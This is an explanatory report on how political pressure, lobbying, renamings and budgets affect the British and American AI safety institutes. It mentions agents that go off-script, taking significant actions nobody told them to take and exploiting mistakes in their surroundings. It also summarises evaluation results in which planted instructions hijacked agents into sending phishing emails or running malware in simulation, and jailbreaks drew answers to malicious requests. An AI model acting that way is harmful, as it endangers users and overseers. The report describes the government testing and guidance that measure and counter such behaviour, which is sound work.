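# How political pressure and industry lobbying affect national AI safety institutes and the timing of safety requirements

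## What national AI safety institutes are and where pressure can be applied

A national AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and researches their risks, usually without any power to regulate the companies that make them. The United Kingdom and the United States launched the first two in November 2023, around the time of the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, England. Japan, Canada, South Korea, Singapore, France and others followed. Their staff are among the few people outside the companies who can examine a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) and tell a government what the model can do, sometimes before its public release. The institutes are also easy to change. A minister can rewrite an institute's tasks, a legislature can cut its funding, and a company can decline to hand over a model. Politicians and companies also argue over the laws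 that would make safety tests compulsory and over when those laws take effect.

### The first institutes and the ones that followed

The British institute grew out of a taskforce on advanced AI that the government announced in April 2023. In *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, Donelan (2023), then technology secretary, told a House of Lords committee that the Prime Minister had announced the institute on 26 October. The government published its functions and scope on 2 November. It has been called the AI Security Institute since February 2025 and, according to its website, is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The American body is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that works on measurement and technical standards. It opened as the AI Safety Institute and, after two name changes, is now the Center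 for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Here, "the US centre" refers to the American body under all three names.

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) grouped the British and American institutes with Japan's, which opened in February 2024. All three were technical government bodies with a mandate limited to the safety of advanced AI, and none had regulatory powers. Their main work was safety testing, but they also did research, helped to develop standards, and cooperated with industry and other governments. They differed a good deal in scale. The British institute had around £100 million and dozens of researchers, the American one had $10 million and about a dozen staff, and the Japanese one planned to do no research and development of its own. Parts of this 2024 description are now out of date.

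The Wikipedia article *Artificial intelligence safety institute* dates the founding of Canada's institute to November 2024 and France's to January 2025. An international network links these institutes. UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* (2025) listed ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US.

The EU's member of that network, the AI Office, has a safety unit and tests models, as the institutes do, but it also enforces the EU AI Act. Araujo and colleagues described its mandate as much broader and stronger than that of the first institutes, and noted that it already had enforcement mechanisms in 2024. A company can refuse a request from the British institute, but if it dislikes a duty under the AI Act, it has to comply, risk a penalty, or persuade legislators to change or postpone the duty.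 So pressure in Europe is aimed mostly at the text and timetable of the law.

### How a test works, and why it cannot stop a release

Someone first has to choose which models to test. In an early account of its methods, Britain's AI Safety Institute (2024) wrote that it could not test every released model. It picked those most likely to have harmful capabilities, judging by rough signs such as the computing power used in training and how widely available the model would be.

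The institute then needs access to the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so the US centre needed no permission to assess GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released with open weights in June 2026. To test a closed model before release, an institute needs the developer's consent, normally given through a voluntary agreement that lets the company withdraw access without legal penalty. The US centre announced such agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in 2026. They cover joint research and testing before and after release, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and build on earlier agreements that the parties had renegotiated to fit directives from the Secretary of Commerce.

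The institutes test models in several ways. Automated question sets measure a model's knowledge broadly but not deeply. In red-teaming, experts try to break a model's safeguards. Uplift studies test whether a person with the model does better at a harmful task than a person with ordinary tools such as a search engine. Agent evaluations examine what the model can do when it plans and uses software with little supervision. In one early result, the British institute found that the accuracy of the language models it examined rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023 on a set of 101 microbiology questions. In another early project, users broke a model's safeguards immediately with basic prompting.

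After an evaluation, the developer receives feedback and the public may receive a report. The British institute keeps the details of its methods secret so that nobody can prepare a model for the test. It publishes only some results and holds back proprietary, sensitive or national-security material. Outsiders therefore cannot easily tell whether a model with no published results passed without incident or had results that the institute chose to withhold.

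Neither the UK nor the US institute can block the release of an AI model. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) stated that the body "is not a regulator", would not certify any system as safe, and would not be responsible for release decisions. The US centre works on similar terms. NIST's official task list, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, describes voluntary agreements, voluntary standards and unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. If either institute found something alarming in an unreleased model, it could warn the developer and its own government.

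Governments had reasons to build the institutes without hard powers. Araujo and colleagues thought this spared the institutes heavy procedure and much political trouble, which let them recruit and move quickly. But it also makes most of what an institute does depend on the continuing goodwill of others.

### Where pressure can act

An institute's mandate is the most basic point where pressure can be applied. A prime minister's announcement and a policy paper set up the British institute, and a later announcement can redirect it. The US centre's mandate extends well beyond testing to include acting as industry's main point of contact in government and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". An office with those duties may still run excellent tests, but it now also has a stake in how other countries regulate the companies whose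 models it examines.

A government can weaken an institute without abolishing it by leaving it short of staff and without a permanent head. Pressure through money and leadership is less visible from outside. América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, an Associated Press report in Spanish, put the US centre's allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. The report also describes the dismissal of a director within days of being hired in April 2026 and the resignation of a successor after a few months.

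Companies have the most direct influence over access, for the reasons already given. Publication is a separate matter, because an institute can keep testing without publishing its results. According to the same Associated Press report, members of Congress began asking in August 2026 why the US centre had suddenly stopped releasing its reports on the safety of certain AI systems. The centre still asked for public comment on a draft document about test methods, in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a notice of 24 November ("SI" is super intelligence, President Trump's preferred term for AI). But guidance on how to test is much less awkward for a company than a published finding about its own model.

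The last point where pressure can be applied is the law that would make tests compulsory, and it affects the others. Araujo and colleagues suggested that government status had probably helped the institutes negotiate access, since companies that refused could expect tougher enforcement later. If that is right, a company that helps defeat a testing law avoids compulsory tests and also removes one of its reasons to cooperate voluntarily.

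Who applies the pressure matters as much as where they apply it. A politician may act on an institute out of conviction, rivalry or a wish for control, with no company involved. Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff of the US centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which appears to be pressure of this kind. A company may act alone, by withholding a model or offering expertise that the institute lacks. It may also work through politicians, by asking a legislator or minister for a change it could not make itself.

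The direction of the pressure is also an open question, and not every company intervention is an attempt to weaken oversight. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI called on policymakers to give the US centre more money and support. A large developer might want a strong federal testing body for several reasons, some of them self-interested, such as finding one national tester easier to deal with than fifty state laws.

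### Persuasion and capture

The worst outcome is usually called regulatory capture. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, defined it as industry co-opting regulation so that it puts private welfare ahead of public welfare. They also called industry participation an important part of the policy process, so participation alone is not capture under their definition. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites a broader definition by the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, which includes any process by which special interests affect what the state does. Under that definition, a trade association that corrects a technical error in a draft rule has captured the regulator. The narrower definition is more useful for judging AI policy because it takes public harm into account.

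Capture can occur without bribery, as *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes in arguing against a central AI regulator. It can happen when officials know less than the firms they oversee and turn to those firms for help. *Law Proofing the Future* names three conditions that make capture more likely, and AI meets all of them: rapid innovation, better information on the industry's side, and a few firms that hold most of the resources. Both works cite the danger of capture as a reason for caution about new regulation, whereas the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed worried mainly that capture would leave AI with weak rules or none. Since the concept can support either position, anyone who says a policy "shows capture" also needs to say what the public lost.

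An institute without regulatory powers offers little to capture in the strict sense, since it has no binding rules for companies to weaken. But Araujo and colleagues recorded a concern that officials who depend on companies for access might grow reluctant to criticise them, and that a comfortable voluntary arrangement might reduce support for binding law. They also gave the opposing arguments that public bodies may resist private interests better than industry-led ones, and that an institute that leaves regulation to other agencies can work closely with companies at less risk.

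To an outsider, ordinary persuasion can look much like capture. US agencies generally have to publish a proposed rule, invite comments from anyone, and consider those comments before issuing the final text. Suppose a developer comments that a proposed test would take six weeks rather than two, and the agency extends the deadline. If the developer was right, the rule has improved. If the agency had no way to check the claim and the delay leaves the public exposed, the same change looks more like capture. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) reports the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's argument that a match between a rule and one group's preferences does not by itself establish capture. A postponed deadline suits the companies that face it, but it may also suit an agency that has not finished writing the technical standards.

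### How to tell whether pressure worked

Three main cases are too few for much statistical analysis. Rost (2026) faced the same problem in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, which rated six arrangements for governing AI, including the British institute, and found more strain where the AI system's abilities most exceeded those of its overseers. He noted that two explanations fitted this pattern equally well: the gap in ability might cause the strain, or those arrangements might simply have weaker designs for unrelated reasons. He wrote that six cases could support a hypothesis but no causal claim.

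Process tracing is another method. The researcher lays out the steps of a single case in order and asks what evidence they would expect at each step if the proposed cause were real, and what they would expect if something else were at work. For political pressure and lobbying, this means asking three questions.

- Did the pressure come before the change? A letter that arrives after a minister has decided cannot have moved the decision.
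- Did the text, or the act, move towards what was asked? An official's polite acknowledgement is poor evidence of influence. Tran and colleagues cite a study by Love of 854 US federal rules, in which about two-thirds of agencies' citations of public comments came with no change to the binding text.
- Do other explanations fit as well? A new government, a tight budget, a security incident or an honest change of mind can each produce the outcome that a lobbyist wanted.

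Influence is probable when a case passes all three tests. A case that fails the first is closed unless earlier contacts come to light. Most cases fall between these two, often because private conversations leave no public record. The lack of a record is only weak evidence that nobody applied pressure.

The answers also depend on the kind of source. An official document is strong evidence of what a government decided and when, but much weaker evidence of why, since governments choose which reasons to publish. A news report based on unnamed sources can reveal private requests and motives that governments would leave out of official documents. But readers can't check such a report themselves, so they have to judge it by how many sources it had, how close those sources were to the events, and whether anyone has since confirmed the account on the record. Inferring that one event caused another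 because it happened first is the weakest evidence of the three.

In autumn 2026, a dispute arose over British access to American models. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quotes a September letter in which the British institute wrote that Anthropic had restricted its model Mythos 5.1 to organisations in the US at release. This is good evidence of the restriction, but the quoted lines give no reason for it. Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British testers until the US government had tested them, citing two anonymous sources, one of them a senior US administration official. On this account, a government put pressure on a foreign institute through companies, which is easy to miss when looking only for lobbying.

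On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, said the institute was testing the latest generation of models and his government had worked with Washington and the developers to retain access. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* noted that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*, citing The Telegraph, reported that the White House had reversed course after lobbying by Narayan. The order of events fits that account, but the reported request was only for a delay, so access might have returned without lobbying once the American tests were over. Narayan named only one model, Gemini 4 Argon, which doesn't help decide between the two explanations because it comes from Google and the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic.

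## How governments renamed the institutes and changed their tasks

Between February 2025 and October 2026, the British institute changed its name once and the US centre changed its name twice, all without a vote in any legislature. A British minister announced the first change in a speech, the US commerce secretary announced the second in a press release, and the third followed a presidential order on what federal agencies should call AI. The first two changes came with new descriptions of the institutes' purpose. Commentators disagreed about whether the institutes' work would change, and the US centre has since published enough to partly check whether its work did.

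### Changing a mandate without a vote

The first US AI safety institute depended on an executive order, which is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. A later president can cancel such an order with a signature, whereas an Act of Congress stays in force until Congress repeals it or a court strikes it down. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, on 30 October 2023. The Commerce Department set up the institute that November to support the tasks the order gave the department, according to Nextgov's *NIST unveils strategic vision for AI safety work* (2024). Counsel Stack's reprint of the US Code places the order in a note under the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, but that Act predates the institute and so could not have named it.

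President Trump repealed the order when he returned to office in January 2025. The White House later called the policies he had ended "overreaching and harmful" in *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order had also directed the Commerce Department to require developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results, so the repeal removed the basis for a binding requirement as well as the institute's original mandate.

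It did not close the institute, which was an office inside an existing agency and could carry on until someone decided otherwise. But the institute's position was now uncertain. It had no part in the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, and it narrowly escaped large staff and spending cuts, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership*. Its absence from Paris could mean that the administration no longer wanted it to represent the country, or that the administration had not yet decided what to do with it.

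The British institute was part of the technology secretary's own department, so Peter Kyle could rename it with little paperwork. He announced the change at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) explained the decision in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons committee on science and technology. Her committee could question him about it, but he didn't need its approval.

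### What the US centre lost, kept and gained in 2025

The Trump administration seems to have considered keeping the word "safety". Two unnamed sources told Axios that the new name would be the Center for AI Safety and Leadership. One had seen an early draft of the press release, which kept the body's responsibilities largely the same. At an awards ceremony on 27 May, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described a place where people could ask whether anyone had checked a model and whether it was safe. "And we're not going to regulate it," he added, in remarks quoted by ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

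A week later, on 3 June 2025, Lutnick announced that he was renaming the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and said, "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards." The institute had never had the power to limit anyone, so the remark makes more sense as a comment on the previous administration's AI policy in general.

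The statement's list of tasks is more informative than its rhetoric. The table compares that list with its nearest Biden-era equivalent, the strategic vision that the Commerce Department released in May 2024, and adds some details of the old institute's practice.

| Area | AI Safety Institute, 2024 | CAISI, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks in scope | National security, public safety and individual rights | National security, with a focus on "demonstrable" risks such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons |
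| Testing with companies | Voluntary agreements, including with OpenAI and Anthropic | Voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators |
| Guidance | Test metrics, standards and safety practices | Security guidelines and help with industry's voluntary standards |
| Foreign models | No separate task | Evaluate adversaries' models, look for backdoors and foreign influence, and track their adoption and the state of international competition |
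| Work abroad | Cooperation with partner countries on safety and shared rules | Oppose "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation and ensure US dominance of international standards |

Individual rights are the clearest omission from the 2025 list. ANSI's *Commerce Department Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* (2024) said the old institute covered the full range of risks and gave rights as one of three examples. A model that unfairly rejects job applicants would have fallen within that scope but has no obvious place on the new list. Dropping "public safety" probably matters less, since a biological weapon threatens the public whichever heading it is listed under.

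The six tasks in Lutnick's statement also leave out synthetic content. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* recalled that Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, had spoken in March 2024 about watermarks that would help people tell real content from generated content. However, the 2024 document set out a strategy and the 2025 one listed duties, so the omission doesn't prove that anyone told staff to stop this work.

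The centre kept its core technical tasks. It still had to write guidance, sign voluntary agreements, test models for dangerous capabilities and coordinate with other agencies. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described its primary role as "more or less the same".

The added tasks mostly concern other countries. The old institute had already given some attention to commercial interests, since it talked to allies about a level playing field for companies. But the Department of Commerce said in 2024 that the institute's principles were that beneficial AI depends on safety and that safety depends on science. A duty to oppose foreign regulation is hard to reconcile with those principles. If the centre found a serious weakness in an American model, European regulators could cite the finding to support the rules the centre is supposed to resist.

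A month after the statement, Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also directed the centre to study frontier models from China and publish the results. Neither the plan nor the secretary's list needed a vote.

### The third name

The name CAISSI has a different origin and looks like one result of a rule that applied across the executive branch. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". The full text, as printed in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, covers websites, reports, correspondence and other documents that are not statutes, and does not mention the centre. By 16 October the centre was publishing as CAISSI, and the National Security Agency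 had a Super Intelligence Security Center.

The order gives "SI" the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence, so the centre's field did not narrow to "superintelligence" in the ordinary sense of systems far more capable than people. NIST's current task list for the centre repeats the six tasks of June 2025 almost word for word, with "AI" changed to "SI" and two references to NIST's Information Technology Laboratory changed to "NIST staff".

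The September order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new statutory definition of "SI" that reflected the capabilities described in the order, which emphasizes frontier systems. The order did not itself narrow the definition. If Congress did so later, an office whose duties all refer to "SI" might no longer cover some weaker models.

### Britain's move from safety to security

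Kyle described the British institute's focus as both new and unchanged. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced a new criminal misuse team, run with the Home Office, and presented the change as stronger protection against crime and threats to national security. In his letter to Onwurah, Kyle listed chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as the kinds of risk the new name was meant to convey. But his written statement to UK Parliament described these as priorities the team had "always focussed on". Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, also told The Independent that the focus "from the start has been on security".

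The dispute was mostly about bias and free speech. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle said the institute's staff "are not deciding what counts as bias or discrimination" and were not looking into freedom of speech. His department then described the institute's scope in similar terms, saying it "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported that Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the social effects of technology, was "deeply concerned". He said the government had earlier committed to tackling a range of harms to people and society through the institute, and it was unclear who would now do so.

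The record from 2023 supports Birtwistle on the mandate. When the government launched the institute, it promised to explore risks ranging from social harms such as bias and misinformation to a complete loss of human control over AI. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* called the new remit a significant departure from that goal. Kyle and Hogarth may still have been right about the work. If staff had spent most of their time on weapons and cyberattacks, the institute had done little to keep the promise, and dropping it would have barely changed their work. The change would still matter to anyone who had relied on the promise.

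The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, worried that the British government was turning towards military and security uses of frontier AI. Its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* cited the British institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory as a sign of this shift. It argued that such uses bring their own security risks, because the models have weaknesses that attackers can exploit.

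The wording of the British mandate has since become broader again. The AI Security Institute's page on GOV.UK describes its mission as helping governments to understand "the risks posed by advanced AI", and does not limit these to security risks. The page also lists the institute under the Cabinet Office, the department that coordinates government business, while the institute's own website lists it under the science department.

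### What the US centre published afterwards

The American body continued to produce substantial work for at least the first year after its 2025 renaming, which suggests that the change had not severely weakened it. In *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, NIST said on 5 May 2026 that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models. Developers often supplied versions with reduced or removed safeguards, which let testers see what a model could do without the usual refusals.

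The figure shows an active testing programme, which is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether the pace of testing rose or fell after the renaming. NIST didn't say how many of the evaluations dated from before the renaming or how thorough each one was, and it gave no comparable total for the old institute.

The published reports give more information about quality. NIST published the first large one, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, on 30 September 2025. Staff compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, some public and some built by the centre with universities and other agencies. The best American model solved over 20% more software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

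Staff also planted malicious instructions to try to hijack AI agents. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow them as agents built on the American frontier models. Some sent phishing emails or ran malware inside a simulation. When staff used a common jailbreaking technique, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

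These are the kinds of test the old institute ran, with some newer questions added. The centre measured how often models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives and how quickly people were downloading the models, both of which follow from the 2025 task list. Lutnick also framed the results in a new way, saying the report showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The first claim is a fair if boastful summary of the benchmark results, but the second is a trade argument, and a security test of three models from one company can't establish it for foreign AI in general.

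Later reports suggest that the staff were not simply writing to support that message:

- **Kimi K2 Thinking (December 2025).** This model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI trailed the leading American models overall. But NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* also printed a mathematics result on which it scored 93.1% and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 91.8%. The model was heavily censored in Chinese and much less so in English.
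- **DeepSeek V4 Pro (tested in April 2026).** NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* put it about eight months behind the frontier.
- **GLM-5.2 (July 2026).** NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) matched its cyber abilities to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was only four months older. Its safeguards allowed help with developing software exploits, but it resisted hijacking and jailbreaking better than other Chinese open-weight models seemed to.
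- **Kimi K3 (July 2026).** The US centre and the British institute tested this one together, as NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) described. On one set of exploit tasks it scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2. It never managed to run code of its own choosing in 41 tasks on the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, where the strongest comparison models succeeded in 20 on average. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* added that the testers had run only some of their usual evaluations, so their overall estimate was less certain.

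All five reports are about Chinese models, while the results for unreleased models remain largely unpublished. There are innocent reasons for this imbalance, since the Action Plan ordered the centre to publish on Chinese models and anyone can test an open-weight model without asking its developer. A secretary who wanted only good news about American dominance would also not have chosen to publish the GLM-5.2 findings. The pattern still benefits American companies, because the public learns about their competitors' weaknesses in more detail than about their own.

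The centre has also done safety work that critics of the renaming might have expected it to abandon. On 16 October 2026, it and two security agencies issued ten voluntary practices for incidents in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that this definition excludes actions caused by an attacker's hidden instructions. The agencies advise developers to limit what agents can access, to expect them to find and exploit mistakes in their surroundings, and to start or resume training only when leaders are satisfied with the risk assessment. NIST presented the practices as progress on a recommendation in Trump's Action Plan, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

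### A real narrowing or a new label

Carvao (2025), writing for the Harvard Kennedy School a month after Lutnick's announcement, argued that the new American name marked a real shift in priorities, from long-term risk reduction and public accountability to innovation, speed and global competition. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, instead described the "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, and credited it to support from both parties, industry groups and the public.

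Carvao and MacKenzie were both partly right. As Carvao argued, the institute's purpose changed, with rights dropped from its task list and opposition to foreign regulation added. But the testing MacKenzie pointed to did continue, and in some areas more detail about it became public. The new name may even have protected that work. An office called the AI Safety Institute, founded to carry out a Biden order, was an easy target for an administration that was cutting agencies and had already repealed the order. An office for "standards and innovation" gave Republicans a reason to keep the same testers. This is an inference from the sequence of events, since no official has said publicly that the name was meant as protection.

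So the claim that the renamings weakened the work is too broad. The US mandate became narrower on harms to individuals and gained a commercial purpose, but the centre kept its ability to test for cyber, biological and chemical risks for at least a year. It did stop releasing reports on some systems in the summer of 2026, but that was more than a year after the 2025 renaming and before it got its third name. Britain's renaming also removed bias from its institute's stated scope, but there is no sign that security testing suffered.

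### Whether companies asked for the changes

There is very little public evidence that lobbying caused the renamings. In the accounts above of the 2025 American change, only MacKenzie refers directly to industry, and he credits industry groups with helping to keep the institute's mission alive. Companies stood to gain from an official body that would argue against foreign rules, but that doesn't show they asked for one. The administration had its own publicly stated dislike of AI regulation, which it had acted on in January by repealing the Biden order. The word "safety" was in the draft name but was dropped in the last weeks before the announcement, and it is not publicly known who made that decision or why.

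The British government announced an agreement with Anthropic on the same day as the institute's new name. The agreement was about using AI to help the economy grow, and nothing in the announcement suggests that Anthropic wanted the institute to drop bias from its scope. A diplomatic motive is also possible. Kyle disclaimed any interest in bias and free speech less than a month after Trump returned to office, and the institute depended on American companies for models, so it had reason to avoid a quarrel with the new administration. No document published so far connects the two events.

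The September 2026 order came closest in time to a meeting with industry. Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* that Trump signed it after a White House summit with technology executives, some of whom signed a separate accord that day. The Hindustan Times reported that the order aimed to improve the public's increasingly negative view of AI, and cited a poll in which 71% of respondents preferred stricter guardrails. The newspaper did not report that any executive had asked for the new term, though executives would presumably welcome a better image for their products.

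## How budgets and the lack of a founding law limit the institutes

Howard Lutnick could rename the US centre with a press release because no Act of Congress had created it. The centre's funding is insecure for the same reason. Congress decides each year how much the centre may spend, and for three years in a row the amount was about $10 million. During 2026, members of both parties, President Trump's science adviser and OpenAI all said the centre needed more money. At the start of December, the centre still had no founding law.

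### Permission to exist and money to spend

Congress normally creates and funds a federal programme through two kinds of law. An authorisation creates or continues the programme, sets its tasks and usually names a sum that Congress may later provide. An appropriation provides the money, normally for one fiscal year, which runs from 1 October to 30 September. Neither guarantees the other. Congress can authorise $100 million but appropriate only $10 million, and an agency can spend part of its general appropriation on an office that no law has set up.

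The US centre has no statutory authorisation, as FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* noted in June 2026. NIST funds it from the yearly appropriation for its laboratories. A commerce secretary would not have to change a founding law to close the centre or merge it with another office.

The yearly act can also offer some protection. According to MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B ‘Minibus’ Funding Deal*, the act for fiscal 2026 stops agencies from eliminating a programme, or cutting its staff or funding by more than 5%, without approval from Congress. This rule may well cover the centre, but Congress has to renew it each year.

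Annual funding also tends to arrive late. Fiscal 2026 began on 1 October 2025, but Trump did not sign the act that funds NIST until 23 January 2026, according to fedbudgetguy's chronology in the budget newsletter *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (C-J-S)*. Funding first lapsed, and the government shut down until 12 November, when Trump signed a stopgap law that ran to 30 January. Such laws usually hold spending at the previous year's level and forbid new activities, so an office that expects to grow has to wait. Congress was late again for fiscal 2027. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released five of its funding bills on 12 November 2026, six weeks into the fiscal year.

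Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who has led the House effort to write the centre into law, gave a different reason for doing so in January 2026. He told a hearing it was "unhealthy for us to have every successive administration spin up a brand-new agency", as MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI* reported. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, agreed that the centre should have a founding law, but he wanted it to focus on standards. A law that covered standards in detail and testing only briefly would make the centre permanent but weaken its claim to do testing, which is what makes it unusual.

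### Three years at $10 million

The centre received $10 million in each of the fiscal years 2024, 2025 and 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. It opened in fiscal year 2024.

The 2026 figure came out of a broader dispute over science spending. The White House had asked for deep cuts, including at NIST, and Congress rejected most of them. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce, Justice and Science Bill* quotes the statement that congressional negotiators published with the deal. The statement gives NIST "no less than $55,000,000" for AI research and measurement, of which "up to $10,000,000" is for the centre. Because the centre's share has a maximum but no minimum, NIST could have given it $3 million and still followed the wording.

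NIST seems to have used the whole amount. Its *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* puts the centre's existing base at $11 million. It also lists $56 million for all AI work in 2026. That is $1 million above the floor, which may account for the difference.

Axios reported that the institute narrowly escaped large cuts in early 2025, but the rest of NIST lost posts. The budget submission lists 2,675 posts in the laboratory account for fiscal 2025 and 2,450 for 2026, a fall of 8%. Posts in AI rose from 81 to 93 over the same period, which suggests that the administration spared AI. These yearly totals do not separate dismissals from resignations, retirements and the removal of vacant posts, so they can't show how many people the administration dismissed in its first months.

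The same document suggests that money was not the only limit. In fiscal 2025 NIST committed $38.2 million of the $51 million it had for AI, and it had the equivalent of 67 full-time staff in its 81 AI posts. The document gives no reason for the funding gap and no separate figures for the centre, but slow hiring would explain at least part of the gap.

For fiscal 2027 the administration asked Congress to cut NIST's budget from $1.847 billion to $853.9 million. About two-thirds of that drop comes from ending one-off projects that members of Congress had added for 2026. Much of the rest comes from cuts to programmes, such as 32% from quantum science and 35% from biotechnology. AI is the only programme that would get an increase. All $16 million of it would go to the centre, bringing the centre's total to $27 million.

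*NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a June presentation by two NIST officials, gave the total as $28 million. The two figures probably reflect different starting points. The request for AI is $17 million above what Congress provided for 2026, but $16 million above that sum adjusted for inflation.

NIST planned to spend $11 million of the increase on rapid testing of American and foreign systems. The other $5 million would pay for research and published evaluations that promote "frontier AI that protects free speech and American values", a political aim that is odd in a measurement budget. NIST forecast that the centre would publish eight evaluation reports in 2027 with the extra money and four without it, rising to twelve with it and five without it by 2029. NIST made those forecasts before the summer when the centre stopped releasing some of its reports, and a larger budget would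 not by itself get those reports published.

House appropriators had drafted their own version by June. It restored some of NIST's other programmes and gave its laboratories $725.4 million, slightly less than the administration wanted. Gates and Szakal did not show how much of this money would go to the centre.

### What each budget buys

NIST's request lists the 34 posts that the increase would fund and their pay, which allows a rough estimate of staffing. Twenty-nine of the posts are technical, including AI evaluation scientists and specialists in offensive cyber operations. These pay $143,913 or $169,279, depending on grade, with an average of about $153,000. Benefits add roughly 37%, so one technical employee would cost about $209,000 a year. Pay and benefits for all the new staff would take up 32% of the increase, and the rest would go to contracts, equipment and other costs.

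The table applies those figures to the centre's actual and possible budgets, and to the British institute's. The lower estimate assumes that 32% of the budget goes to technical staff. The upper estimate assumes that all of it does, which is unrealistic because the institutes also need computers and managers. The results are rounded.

| Budget | Amount per year | Technical staff, lower estimate | Technical staff, upper estimate |
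|---|---|---|---|
| US centre, fiscal 2024–2026 | $10 million | 15 | 50 |
| House committee's bill, fiscal 2027–2032 | $20 million | 30 | 95 |
| Administration's request, fiscal 2027 | $27 million | 40 | 130 |
| British institute, at NIST's pay rates | about $80 million | 120 | 380 |
| Obernolte's withdrawn amendment | $100 million | 150 | 480 |

The lower estimate is probably more accurate, since it is close to the dozen or so staff that Araujo and colleagues counted in 2024. The centre can also borrow people from other agencies and work with universities, which helps explain how such a small office has completed dozens of evaluations.

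A bigger budget at the same pay would fund more posts without making any of them more attractive. Kratsios told the House Science Committee in July 2026 that the experts the centre needs could easily earn more in the private sector. He wanted to recruit them for "tours of duty", meaning short periods working in government. This might attract people who see public service as a good career step, but an office that relies on short stays will keep losing its most experienced testers, often to the companies whose models they tested.

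The British figure in the table comes from the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (November 2026), which put the centre's $10 million at about one-eighth of the British institute's annual budget but did not specify the year. That implies around $80 million, or £60 million at an assumed rate of $1.33 to the pound. Araujo and colleagues' 2024 figure of around £100 million would be about $133 million at the same rate, but it may describe a starting fund that the institute could spend over more than one year.

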